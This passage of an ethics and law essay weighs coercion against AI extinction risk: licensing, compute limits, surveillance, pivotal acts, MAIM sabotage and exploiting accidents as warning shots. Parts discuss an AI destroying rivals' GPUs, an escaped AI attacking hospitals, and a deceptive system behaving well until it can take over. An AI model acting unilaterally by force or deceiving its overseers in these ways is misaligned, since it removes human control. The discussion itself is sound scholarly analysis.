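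5. When a threat is grave and widespread but uncertain, the duty to protect life includes precaution. States must therefore assess the danger from AI and regulate the companies that create it.

The argument depends on how clear a threat must be before a state has to act. When someone complains that the police failed to protect a particular person, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to that person's life. The risk of extinction from AI would probably fail this test, because nobody can show that it is immediate. Druzin and colleagues rely on a looser standard from the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights. The committee expects states to respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, even if nobody dies. In a case against Australia, it considered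 what rising seas might do in 10 to 15 years.

A danger that the heads of the leading AI companies have publicly described is surely foreseeable. But the looser standard has no stated lower limit, so it doesn't show how a state should treat a danger that experts can describe but consider extremely unlikely.

Lawyers also dispute the legal basis for precaution. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general principle of law, and some scholars think it applies only to the environment. The Human Rights Committee endorsed it when writing about environmental damage and climate change. Extending it to AI is a reasonable inference, since people have as much interest in surviving a disaster caused by AI as one caused by a flood, but no court has to accept that inference.

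Another dispute is over who bears the burden of proof. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to treat precaution as reversing that burden. Druzin and colleagues would still place it on AI developers, because developers hold most of the relevant information.

Critics of regulation also point to its downsides. The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that AI's benefits are certain while the danger is speculative. Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), objected that precaution can forbid everything, including regulation, because regulating may also do serious harm. Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein himself accepts precaution against a possible catastrophe to which nobody can assign a probability, as long as regulators choose the cheapest effective means. Their reply answers those who want no regulation, but it helps less in choosing between a licence and a ban, since a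 ban might lead to the deaths of many patients.

Human rights treaties also bind states, not companies, so the farmer can't use them to sue an AI developer directly. She has to argue that a state failed to control the developer. According to the European Court, a state must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of a dangerous activity, but has some freedom in how it does so. Druzin and colleagues don't say which form AI regulation should take.

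### Three tests for coercion

Even people who want a very small state can accept some coercion to reduce AI risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, Nozick held late in life that a society may coercively demand only respect for negative rights, which are rights not to be treated in certain ways. If imposing a grave risk of death infringes such a right, a state limited to enforcing negative rights may stop an AI company from imposing that risk. But it may not tax a baker to pay for safety research merely because the research would do good.

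A state that restricts AI should meet tests of necessity, proportionality and equal treatment. The EU's Court of Justice likewise requires precautionary restrictions to be objective and non-discriminatory. Suppose a town wants to make a dangerous road safer. Closing the road is unnecessary if a speed limit would prevent nearly all the deaths. If the road has caused only minor injuries, closing it is disproportionate even if nothing else would help. And if the town bans only red cars, it treats drivers differently even though they are equally dangerous.

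Under a licensing system, a company would need a regulator's permission to train or release a powerful model, and would get it only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. This limits entrepreneurs' freedom to do business and researchers' freedom to investigate, but airlines and nuclear plants operate under similar limits. Licensing also seems necessary, because companies can withdraw less restrictive voluntary promises, as Anthropic did, and making companies pay for the harm they cause is no use if the harm is extinction.

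Licensing could still treat companies unequally. If an application costs 10 million dollars, OpenAI can easily afford it, but a small competitor may have to close. A regulator can reduce this unfairness by basing its demands on what a model can do, so that a small company with a harmless model has little to prove.

A licensing office could also divide a single allowance of risk among competing companies. Nozick noticed that, without a state, nobody has the authority to decide who may use part of such an allowance.

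A state could instead limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Frontier models need huge data centres, so a high limit would restrict almost nobody else, but a low one would also restrict universities and weather forecasters, who may use the same chips for harmless work. Computing power is easy to measure but only a rough sign of danger, so a limit based on it alone may stop a large, harmless model while allowing a small, dangerous one. If developers learn to build dangerous systems with less computing power, the state will have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction will restrict more people who endanger nobody.

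A ban on training superhuman systems restricts freedom more than a licensing requirement does, so it is necessary only if licensing would not protect people well enough. Licensing would be inadequate if nobody knew how to make such a system safe, or if regulators couldn't tell a safe system from a dangerous one. In practice, a licensing requirement that no company can yet meet is a ban until one does, which makes it easier to justify than a permanent ban.

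Whether a ban is proportionate depends on how likely extinction is. Most people would give up the freedom to build one kind of machine to avoid a 5 percent chance of extinction, but it would be absurd to give it up to avoid a chance of 1 in 10^30, Häggström's figure. Equal treatment requires a ban to cover governments too, because an army that builds a superhuman system endangers bystanders as much as a company that builds one.

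A state has to monitor people to enforce any of these rules. Inspectors might track chip sales, visit data centres or read engineers' messages. A company has little claim to keep its server room private if what happens there might kill everyone, whereas its employees have a strong claim to privacy at home. A health inspector may enter a restaurant's kitchen without warning, but she needs evidence against the cook in particular to search his bedroom. Reading an engineer's private messages should also require evidence against that engineer, unless records of chips and electricity could never reveal a secret project.

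Existing law is much milder than these proposals. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and imposes stricter duties on riskier systems. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, but they don't need permission to train these models. The duties for "high-risk" systems include giving human overseers a way to stop the system. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and these duties will now begin in December 2027 at the earliest. Druzin and colleagues complain that the Act doesn't directly confront the risk of extinction.

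### What a state owes the people it restricts

An epileptic man might drive all his life without hurting anyone. If his neighbours forbid him to drive, they become safer, but he loses a great deal in a society built around cars. Nozick thinks they may forbid it but must compensate him for the disadvantage, for example by paying for taxis. Someone might object that if the neighbours have a right to stop him, they owe him nothing, and if they don't, they should let him drive. Nozick replies that their right may depend on compensating him.

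Nozick's rule doesn't require compensation for everyone who loses something through a prohibition. A woman who stops a man from playing Russian roulette on her owes him nothing for his lost fun. Nor do residents owe a manufacturer the profits it would have made from a cheap but dangerous process. Nozick asks whether a prohibition leaves someone worse off than people normally are, rather than worse off than he would otherwise have been. An epileptic who is forbidden to drive is owed compensation because he can't do what almost everyone else does, while the manufacturer is not, because it can still earn a living in the ways open to other people.

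An AI company is like the manufacturer. Hardly anyone builds superhuman systems, and a company barred from building them can still sell translation software or tools for radiologists. It might lose hundreds of billions of dollars in future profits, but Nozick's rule doesn't cover such losses. The company could reply that it only wants to write software, which millions of people do. Nozick recognizes that a risky activity can be described as an ordinary one, since even roulette is a way of "having fun", which everyone may do, so he looks at the person's whole situation. A company with other products and engineers with other job offers are not at a disadvantage compared with most people.

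On Nozick's view, a company also couldn't demand whatever people would pay it to stop, because compensation covers only the disadvantage of being stopped. He thinks someone who makes a threatening plan merely to be paid to drop it is like a blackmailer.

People whom a rule restricts by accident have a better claim. If a low limit on computing power stops a university laboratory from studying proteins, the laboratory is like the epileptic because it poses little danger and loses something that similar laboratories normally have. The state should exempt it or help it do the work another way. A company that built data centres before a ban might argue that it followed the law and should get time to adapt. But its investors can't have been entirely surprised by the ban, because the heads of AI companies have warned of extinction since at least 2023.

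Nozick's rule doesn't cover patients who hoped for a cure either. A ban doesn't forbid them from doing anything risky, and they are no worse off than other patients, since nobody has the cure yet. But they can appeal to the same right to life as the farmer. The Human Rights Committee counts life-threatening diseases among the threats that states should address, and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, has encouraged states to use AI to protect people's health and lives.

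Similarly, while a drug regulator waits two years for the results of a trial, some patients die whom the drug would have saved. The regulator doesn't wrong them if it needs the trial to learn whether the drug is safe, but it does wrong those who die because it then leaves the results unread for a year. Likewise, a state wrongs patients if its ban on superhuman AI is broader or longer than safety requires. It should exempt medical systems that don't pose the danger, review the ban regularly, and end it once someone shows that a superhuman system would be safe.

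### A technology that anyone could misuse

All these measures fall mainly on people who build or use powerful AI. A much harder case would be a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the state had to watch everybody.

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and we couldn't uninvent it. As an example, he imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Scientists couldn't keep the method secret for long, and police couldn't confiscate all the glass.

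According to Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. Devastation here means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, about 1.2 billion people today. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, the world can't reliably solve problems that need every country's cooperation, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. If one person in a million would do this, there are about 8,300 such people. The threat of punishment won't deter them, so the state would have to catch them before they act.

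Bostrom describes a possible surveillance system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI software analyses the recordings as they arrive and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He estimates that the system would cost about 140 dollars per person a year, less than 1 percent of the world's economic output. He also mentions that frightened governments might imprison anyone who seemed more than 1 percent likely to try to destroy a city.

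Bostrom thinks a vulnerable world would be a considerable reason to build such capacities, and a stronger one the more likely the hypothesis is to be true, but he gives no overall verdict on whether to build them. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* says critics often misread him, since he calls mass surveillance necessary only if a particular kind of black ball appears.

People have a strong objection to the tag. A company that trains a dangerous model is answerable for the risk it creates, but most people who wore the tag would never have endangered anyone, and they would lose their privacy because of what strangers might do. This objection isn't decisive, since airports search every passenger for the same reason. But an airport search lasts a few minutes, and a traveller who objects can take the train, whereas people could take off the tag only where other sensors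 were watching. The tag might still be justifiable to each wearer if they would otherwise very probably die, since it would protect them too.

Imprisonment is much harder to justify. If the authorities locked up everyone with a 1 percent chance of attacking, about 99 of every 100 prisoners would never have attacked. Nozick asked why the epileptic should bear the full burden of our inability to tell which drivers will prove harmless, and prisoners would have much more reason to ask the same question. Taxi fares can largely compensate someone for not driving, but no payment can make up for ten years in prison. A rights theorist could therefore accept the tags in an extreme emergency and still reject imprisonment.

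Coercion also carries a danger of tyranny. Bostrom acknowledges that universal surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority hunt down dissenters. A world government run by fanatics might never allow anyone to try a better system, which could itself be an existential catastrophe.

A state that sets up such a system is therefore in much the same position as the company in Gamble. Suppose surveillance lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 10 to 2 percent but adds a 5 percent chance of permanent tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad, a consequentialist will accept the system, because the total risk falls from 10 to 7 percent. A deontologist may hesitate, because the state would itself be building the instrument of tyranny, whereas without the system it would only be failing to prevent an attack by somebody else.

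Bostrom considers building the system in advance and keeping it mostly switched off, because there might be only hours or days to react to a black ball. But he quotes a warning that such a system would be hard to dismantle and too useful to anyone who later seized control of it.

AI doesn't yet call for mass surveillance. Bostrom distinguishes technologies that let any individual cause a disaster from those that tempt a few powerful states to act destructively, and mentions AI as a possible example of the second kind. For that kind, he doubts that watching ordinary citizens would help and thinks it might even worsen conflict between states. As long as dangerous systems require enormous data centres, inspectors can monitor those and leave everyone else alone. But Druzin and colleagues warn that the barriers to building advanced AI are falling fast. If a laptop were ever enough, AI would be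 much more like Bostrom's hypothetical bomb, which anyone could make from glass and metal.

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that we needn't assume technology will keep developing. The first objection is less reassuring about AI than about bombs, because a well-meaning developer could cause a disaster by accident. The second suggests that early regulation would be a better policy than mass surveillance. If strict limits on a few companies today would keep dangerous AI out of everyone's reach, they could spare billions of people from surveillance later, so someone who cares about liberty has a reason to favour them.

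### Countries that never agreed

A ban in one country won't protect a Kenyan farmer if another country continues the banned work. A country has a duty not to endanger others even if it hasn't joined a treaty, just as a man has a duty not to play Russian roulette on his neighbours even if he hasn't signed anything. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has said that states can be responsible for significant damage that activities on their territory cause to people abroad.

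It is less clear what states may do about dangerous AI development in another country. International judges have tended to begin with cooperation. When Ireland complained about a British nuclear plant in 2001, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea told the two governments to exchange information about the risks and devise ways of dealing with them. If talks fail, refusing to sell advanced chips to a reckless country is easy to defend, since nobody has a right to another's help in building something dangerous. Broad economic sanctions need a stronger justification because they also hurt people who had no part in the decision. No country may demand limits that it won't accept itself. If Americans exempted their own companies, the Chinese could fairly ask why Americans may endanger them when they may not endanger Americans.

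Bostrom goes further. If a single person could start a pandemic that kills billions, he would regard a state that refused to monitor its citizens closely enough to prevent this as a "delinquent" member of the international community, even if it refused because its constitution protects privacy. But other states have a weaker case for coercing a state that declines to make its citizens wear cameras than one that trains a dangerous AI system, because it only fails to prevent what one of its citizens might do and does not endanger foreigners itself. They should first look for narrower safeguards it could accept, such as tight control of the few laboratories that make a dangerous ingredient. If no such safeguard would work and billions of people would probably die, its citizens' love of privacy would no longer justify the refusal, because they would be refusing protection on behalf of everyone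 the pandemic could reach.

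## Unilateral force, pivotal acts and the limits of constraints

A state that coerces a foreign AI developer at least acts for its own citizens, whereas a company or activist that did the same would act for people who never asked for its protection. Some AI researchers have nevertheless argued that a careful developer may have to stop all other developers by force, because governments won't do it in time.

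### Pivotal acts

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a decisive intervention a "pivotal act", which he defines as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. He made the definition narrow so that researchers can't apply it to work that helps only a little. Raising humanity's chance of survival from 50 to 51 percent would be very good but not pivotal, because the danger would be almost as great as before.

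A pivotal act needn't involve force. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI system copies the minds of fifty researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that they do about 27 years of safety research each day. His better-known example is burning all GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that no AI system could be weak enough to be harmless yet powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a deadly one.

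The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks that merely planning a forcible pivotal act does harm. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) sets out an argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that he had heard from dozens of people. AGI is AI that can do whatever human minds can do.

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it very carefully with human values.
2. If the first group to build safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system that kills everyone.
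3. So the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

Critch largely accepts the first two statements but denies that the third follows. Before a company has AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities. It can show these to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and those outsiders can then help regulate the technology. The argument overlooks this because it assumes the company must do everything itself.

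The plan also causes trouble long before anyone carries it out. The company has to hire people who can tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Other institutions will avoid working with the company, and its staff will start to distrust one another as their numbers grow. If the company gets a powerful system, it will be under pressure to use it before a rival can intervene. Rivals who hear of the plan will fear for their own safety and take more risks to build such a system first.

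A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* complained that Critch lists the difficulties of acting alone without comparing them to the difficulty of getting all the major governments to act together. Critch answered that his critics consider only the consequences of the act and ignore the consequences of intending it. That is a fair point about what the comparison should include, but he still hasn't made it. Someone who is sure that governments will never act could accept everything he says about distrust and racing and still think a unilateral pivotal act is humanity's best chance.

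Critch accepts force in some cases. He thinks humanity should have ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as an AI system escaping onto the internet, but that AI developers shouldn't be the ones who plan to build or use them. In a second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he imagines several states and companies each contributing part of a worldwide defence against rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked in reply who would run it and what violence it would involve against countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. He said he had talked about burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are. Spreading the work among many institutions doesn't remove the coercion, as he points out, but it does stop any single company from deciding whom to coerce.

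### If nothing went wrong

Critch mostly objects to what might go wrong. Suppose a company's AI disables every dangerous project overnight, makes no mistakes and starts no war. A consequentialist who worried only about error, escalation and distrust would approve.

A passer-by who wrestles the revolver away from a man playing Russian roulette on his neighbour does nothing wrong, even though she has no authority to do it. So a deontologist who objects to the company's action needs a reason beyond its lack of authority. One difference is that anyone can see the danger the passer-by responds to, while the company would act on a theory that many experts reject. Another is that a court can later decide whether she went too far, but the company might be too powerful afterwards for any court to judge it.

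Another objection concerns people who pose no threat. If the company burned all GPUs, it would destroy chips belonging to hospitals and weather services, and some patients might die. Consequentialists would count these deaths and find them few compared with extinction. A deontologist would say that each patient had a claim not to be killed. The doctrine of double effect might still justify the company's act if it foresaw the deaths without intending them and had no safer way to prevent the catastrophe.

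The company would also dominate everyone else. Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kindly master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because he could interfere whenever he liked. A company that could disable any computer on Earth would have that kind of power over everyone. It could give up the power after using it once, but then somebody could rebuild the dangerous projects. So a forcible pivotal act probably protects people only if someone keeps the power to repeat it.

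### Whom one may attack in defence

Philosophers who study self-defence first ask whether the target of defensive force is liable. Someone is liable to a harm if she has lost her right against it through her own actions, so that the harm doesn't wrong her. The roulette player is liable because he knowingly endangers his neighbour for no good reason. A developer who sincerely believes her system is safe is a harder case.

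In *Killing in War* (2009), Jeff McMahan discusses a woman who looks after her car and drives carefully. A freak fault sends the car towards a pedestrian, who can save himself only by killing her. McMahan thinks she is liable to be killed, because she chose to drive and knew that cars can kill. Other philosophers hold that only people who are to blame for a threat are liable, so on their view the pedestrian would be killing an innocent woman. Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Self-Defense* (1991) goes further than McMahan and argues that people can lose their right not to be killed even if they bear no responsibility for the threat they pose.

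If liability requires blame, a developer who has honestly and carefully investigated the danger isn't liable. One who avoids reading her company's risk reports may be, like a landlord who won't have his boiler tested. On McMahan's and Thomson's views, a developer's sincerity doesn't exempt her from liability if her system really is about to kill people. But she and her critics disagree about whether it is, so an attacker who relied on either view would be risking someone's life on his own judgement of the danger.

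Defensive force must be proportionate, and a smaller chance of harm justifies less of it, even when the person posing the threat is plainly reckless. Suppose a man is about to fire an antique pistol at his neighbour for fun, and experts think there is a 5 percent chance that it works. A bystander may knock it out of his hand. It is much less clear that she may kill him, since the pistol would probably do nothing.

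With AI, however, proportionality does little to protect people. A 5 percent chance of extinction amounts to 415 million expected deaths, which would seem to outweigh almost any harm to a few developers. If proportionality were the only condition, even quite small probabilities could justify terrible acts. But defensive force must also be necessary, meaning that it has a reasonable chance of averting the threat and that nothing less harmful would avert it.

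### Why private violence is wrong

An attack on a developer fails this test. If someone killed an engineer, her company would hire another, and if someone destroyed the company, its rivals would continue. Some people defend their jobs at AI companies by saying that someone else would do the same work. To the extent that they are right, violence against them can't prevent the catastrophe. Critics can also still campaign, vote, strike, sue and expose wrongdoing, so violence isn't a last resort. The law is similarly strict. According to Druzin and colleagues, the right to life typically allows lethal force only to prevent an imminent threat to life, and law enforcement may use no more than is "absolutely necessary". An attack on an engineer wouldn't meet the imminence requirement, because nobody can show that a particular engineer's work is about to kill anyone.

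An attacker would also endanger people who aren't liable on any theory, such as cleaners and neighbours. A rule that allowed people to attack anyone they sincerely considered deadly would protect no one. Someone who believed that a pause in AI development would let millions of patients die could use the rule to justify attacking people who campaign for one.

Even a small error rate would be disastrous if everyone judged for themselves. Suppose 100 groups each have an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly concluding that violence is necessary. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. The group that acts will be the one that has misjudged most badly. Scott Alexander's rule against assassination is based partly on the same worry.

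Groups that campaign against superhuman AI have also rejected violence. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an apparent threat from a former member of the protest group Stop AI. The group said it had expelled him after he assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence, and had told the police he might be a danger to AI developers. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt, condemned the April 2026 petrol bomb attack on Sam Altman's home. Stop AI also owed it to AI developers to warn the police, because the developers keep their right not to be attacked, whatever the group thinks of their work.

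### States that sabotage each other's projects

The case for force is stronger when a state uses it, because a state has armed forces, spies and some claim to defend its people. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. Since every state expects this, each has a reason not to try. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the sabotage could begin with cyberattacks and escalate in steps, in extreme cases to the destruction of data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would endanger fewer people.

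MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers deter attacks by threatening to retaliate. But under MAIM, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out, a state sabotages a rival's project to prevent dominance, before the rival has attacked anybody. This makes it harder to call the sabotage self-defence. The UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force, and the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* describes the right of self-defence as a response to an actual or imminent armed attack. Training a model isn't an armed attack, even if the model could later help to plan one.

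Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assess the proposal in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, quote them as calling threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. They regard the state that seeks total dominance as the aggressor. They add that even its allies could fairly object, because it might lose control of its system and endanger them too.

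This reply is convincing if a state has announced that it means to dominate the others. A man building a machine to enslave his neighbours can't complain if they break in before he switches it on. But a state may want superintelligence to cure diseases, or because it fears its rival will build it first. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals can't trust assurances about a state's aims. If distrust were enough to justify force, however, states could justifiably attack almost any country that was growing stronger.

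A clear line would help, because a state that knowingly crosses it has less ground for complaint. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with minimal human oversight. David Abecassis objects that such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too soon for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections expect this to take months or years.

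Rehman and colleagues also warn that a state with poor intelligence might strike too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this could happen, but blame the race for superintelligence rather than their proposal. Blaming the race is only partly fair, since a state that adopts a policy of preventive sabotage chooses to act on whatever information it has. Hendrycks and Khoja also propose inspections and other ways to verify what each side is doing, which would reduce the danger of mistakes.

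The threat also might not work. Rehman and colleagues observe that a state loses its programme whether it gives in or is attacked, so it may as well carry on and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would still slow the state down and force it to spend money on defences that could have gone to research.

The necessity condition also requires states to try safer methods first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, favour cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, and doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate all the others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could make rivals more confident that it wouldn't use advanced AI to trample them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI industry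 more resilient, so that the country could withstand the transition without lashing out. If any of these approaches protected people nearly as well as sabotage, sabotage would be wrong even against a reckless state.

The people who live near a target matter too. In *Bombing Clouds*, Buzatu (2026) describes Iranian strikes in March 2026 on Amazon data centres in the Gulf, amid claims that commercial cloud services were supporting military targeting. Buzatu argues that data centres which support military AI may sometimes be lawful targets. But the same buildings can hold the records of bank customers and hospital patients who have threatened nobody. An attack could also start a much larger war because, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes, the two leading AI countries both have nuclear weapons. The paper suggests that they probably would not fight a preventive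 war over AI, partly because politicians are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

A treaty could place limits on force that a single state might not accept alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft that would let members act against a state developing superintelligence. They could use narrowly targeted airstrikes only after diplomacy had failed, and would have to stop once they had removed the threat. Members would also give up developing superintelligence themselves. Otherwise, a state could sabotage a rival's project while continuing its own, like Vera poisoning her neighbour's tiger and keeping hers. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* reads the MAIM proposal as requiring similar restraint at home. A saboteur that continued its own project would be protecting its lead, and the people endangered by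 that project would have no reason to accept its appeal to self-defence.

### Accidents as warning shots

Defensive force falls on people who are supposed to have created a threat, whereas another proposal concerns harm to people who have created none. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that an AI accident could serve as a warning shot, a disaster small enough to survive but alarming enough to win support for a ban. If safety researchers prevent every small accident, the public may grow complacent, and nobody will stop the development of a system that kills everyone. So it might be better to put more effort into using an accident to secure a ban.

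Sterri and Skjelbred criticise this in *Automation and Its Discontents*. They doubt that it is permissible to greatly increase the chance of serious accidents for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. They also question whether the strategy would work. Companies could describe a small accident as a glitch they can fix, while a large one might come too late. A deceptive system might also behave well until it was strong enough to take over, in which case there would be no warning.

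Cappelen and colleagues reply that they never proposed causing accidents. They accept that taking resources away from prevention could make accidents more likely, but deny that this counts as allowing accidents in the morally relevant sense. In their view, a person allows an accident when she would ordinarily be expected to help and knows that she could have prevented it. Otherwise everyone would be allowing accidents all the time, since nobody does everything possible to prevent them.

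Suppose Lena wants a ban on AI systems that control trains.

- She tampers with a system so that a train crashes. She causes the deaths and uses the passengers as the surgeon in Transplant uses his patient.
- She is the railway's safety engineer, notices a fault and says nothing because a crash would help her campaign. She only allows the deaths, but she had a duty to report the fault, and her plan depends on people dying.
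- She reads about a crash in the newspaper and cites it in a speech the next day. She uses an accident that she could not have prevented, and wrongs nobody as long as she tells the truth.

The proposal is easy to defend if it means giving more speeches, but harder to defend if a donor moves money from accident prevention to a campaign that is ready to exploit the next accident. If she thinks the campaign will save more lives, she resembles a charity that stops handing out smoke alarms to lobby for a fire code. If she wants more accidents, the doctrine of double effect counts against her, since she intends the harm as a means. Markoc argues in a 2016 thesis that such intentions never affect whether an act is permissible, though they may show what kind of person someone is. On that view, whether the donor's choice is permissible depends only on what she owed the victims.

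An AI developer owes much more than a donor does to the people its systems might harm. It must not neglect the safety of those systems in the hope that an accident will persuade politicians to act, because it has to prevent the harm it might cause. The same applies to a safety researcher who takes a job at the developer and then lets known faults through.

Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use the anger that follows when AI replaces workers. They think campaigners might even support policies that speed up automation and oppose measures that soften its effects. They call this ethically dubious but less so than exploiting accidents, since people generally accept that a firm may replace workers with machines if it gives them proper notice. The comparison is too generous, because a firm that buys a machine to cut costs gains nothing from its former workers' suffering, whereas a campaigner who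 speeds up layoffs to make people angry needs them to suffer. Sterri and Skjelbred also acknowledge that the plan might fail if the public found out about it, which suggests that the workers would reject it.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that labour unrest would produce a lasting ban anyway. They know of no good example of a country permanently banning automation because of such unrest, although they trace New Jersey's continuing ban on self-service petrol to worries about automation. Unrest in one country also does little to change another country's policy, and AI becomes harder to give up as an economy uses it more widely.

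### When the stakes are high enough

All these constraints might seem absurd if the alternative is that everyone dies. Threshold deontologists agree that the constraints would then give way. The legal philosopher Michael Moore defends this position in *Placing Blame* (1997) and compares a constraint to a dam. The bad consequences of respecting the constraint can build up behind it without effect until they spill over the top.

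The legal philosopher Larry Alexander objects in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) that any threshold is arbitrary. If a surgeon may kill one patient to save 1,000 people but not to save 999, the thousandth person's life seems to decide whether the killing is allowed, though it is worth no more than anyone else's. Worse, if only 999 people are in danger, someone could push one more person into danger and then be allowed to kill the patient to save all 1,000.

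A threshold deontologist can reply that many real boundaries are vague. No particular minute separates day from night, but noon is still day. She can also say that people whom someone has deliberately endangered don't count towards the threshold. These replies make the view more plausible, but they don't explain why the threshold should be near 1,000 rather than near a million. The exact figure hardly matters for human extinction, because 8.3 billion deaths would exceed any reasonable threshold.

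If a threshold deontologist allows killing an innocent person to prevent 10,000 expected deaths, someone could kill to lower the chance of extinction by slightly more than one in a million. Anyone who took AI risk seriously could find or imagine such an opportunity, so the constraint would hardly ever bind. A threshold deontologist should therefore require that the catastrophe be likely and that violating the constraint would probably prevent it. The victim is certain to die, so she can reasonably ask for more than a tiny chance that her death will save somebody.

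AI researchers' estimates of the risk differ enormously, so it matters whose estimate counts. If each person may rely on their own, those with the highest estimates gain the most freedom to violate rights. The company in Gamble could also appeal to the threshold to justify endangering everyone, and a saboteur could appeal to it to justify attacking the company. People who want an exception to a constraint are badly placed to judge whether it is justified, so the evidence should at least convince competent people who don't share their plans.

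A rights-based view would sometimes permit unilateral force. If an AI system were visibly copying itself across the internet and attacking hospitals, a technician could justifiably cut the power to somebody else's data centre without waiting for a committee. She would infringe the owner's property rights, but that takes a much smaller emergency to justify than killing does. For example, a driver may smash a farmer's gate to save one bleeding passenger.

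### The Stakes Principle

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggest a principle that would weaken constraints further. Mogensen (2019), in *Staking our future*, calls it the Stakes Principle. On this principle, when much more value is at stake than usual, constraints tend to become insignificant, and so do prerogatives, which are permissions to pursue one's own projects instead of the best outcome. One should then do whatever is best. Longtermism about value is the view that the best options are usually those with the best prospects for the far future. Greaves and MacAskill use the Stakes Principle to argue from this view that we ought to choose those options.

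Mogensen thinks there are strong grounds to reject the principle. Scanlon's Transmitter Room case suggests one. With enough viewers, their annoyance could add up to more than Jones's agony, but high total stakes don't guarantee that any individual has a strong claim.

Mogensen also appeals to the non-identity problem. If a bad policy makes life bleaker in 300 years, the people alive then would probably never have been born under a better one. As long as their lives are worth living, it is hard to say the policy made them worse off. Mogensen therefore argues that we can plausibly deny that we must improve the far future merely because doing so would be best.

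Neither point makes extinction unimportant. Each viewer in Transmitter Room loses only a few minutes of football, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill everyone alive, and these people exist whatever anyone decides. A threshold deontologist can therefore reject the Stakes Principle and still allow a constraint to be overridden to save them. But she can't reach the threshold more easily by combining a tiny probability with trillions of possible future lives, as someone who relied on the Stakes Principle could.

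## Where rights-based and consequentialist priorities agree and differ

The table below separates two groups of consequentialists because they disagree sharply about AI. Longtermists count all the trillions of possible future people, who dominate their calculations, while others count only people who already exist. The table's deontologists accept constraints that give way only in an emergency, and its contractualists don't let many weak objections outweigh a much stronger one. Verdicts marked with a dagger (†) are inferred from a view's principles, and the rest come from philosophers or organisations named in the text.

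| Intervention | Consequentialism counting all future lives | Consequentialism counting only existing people | Constraint-based deontology | Contractualism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research by developers | A high priority unless it speeds up the race† | Worth doing, since it lowers the risk without delay† | A duty that comes with building AI† | A duty to everyone the developer endangers† |
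| The same research funded as charity | Among the best uses of money | Good if it saves more lives than other charities† | Admirable but usually optional† | Usually a lower priority than bed nets |
| Transparency and outside audit | Good if they lower the risk† | Good if they cause little delay† | A duty to the people endangered† | A duty, since it costs developers little† |
| A coordinated slowdown | Worth even a long delay | Often worth a short delay | Required if developers can't show safety; states may enforce it within limits† | Justified if waiting makes AI much safer† |
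| Joining the race to improve it | Right if it lowers the total risk† | Right if it saves more lives than it costs† | Wrong unless it protects the people it endangers and nothing safer would† | Wrong if it leaves someone much worse off† |
| A pivotal act | Right if it would work and nothing better would† | Right only if the risk is high, since it also delays cures† | Wrong except in an extreme emergency† | Wrong unless it is justifiable even to those it harms† |

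### The six interventions

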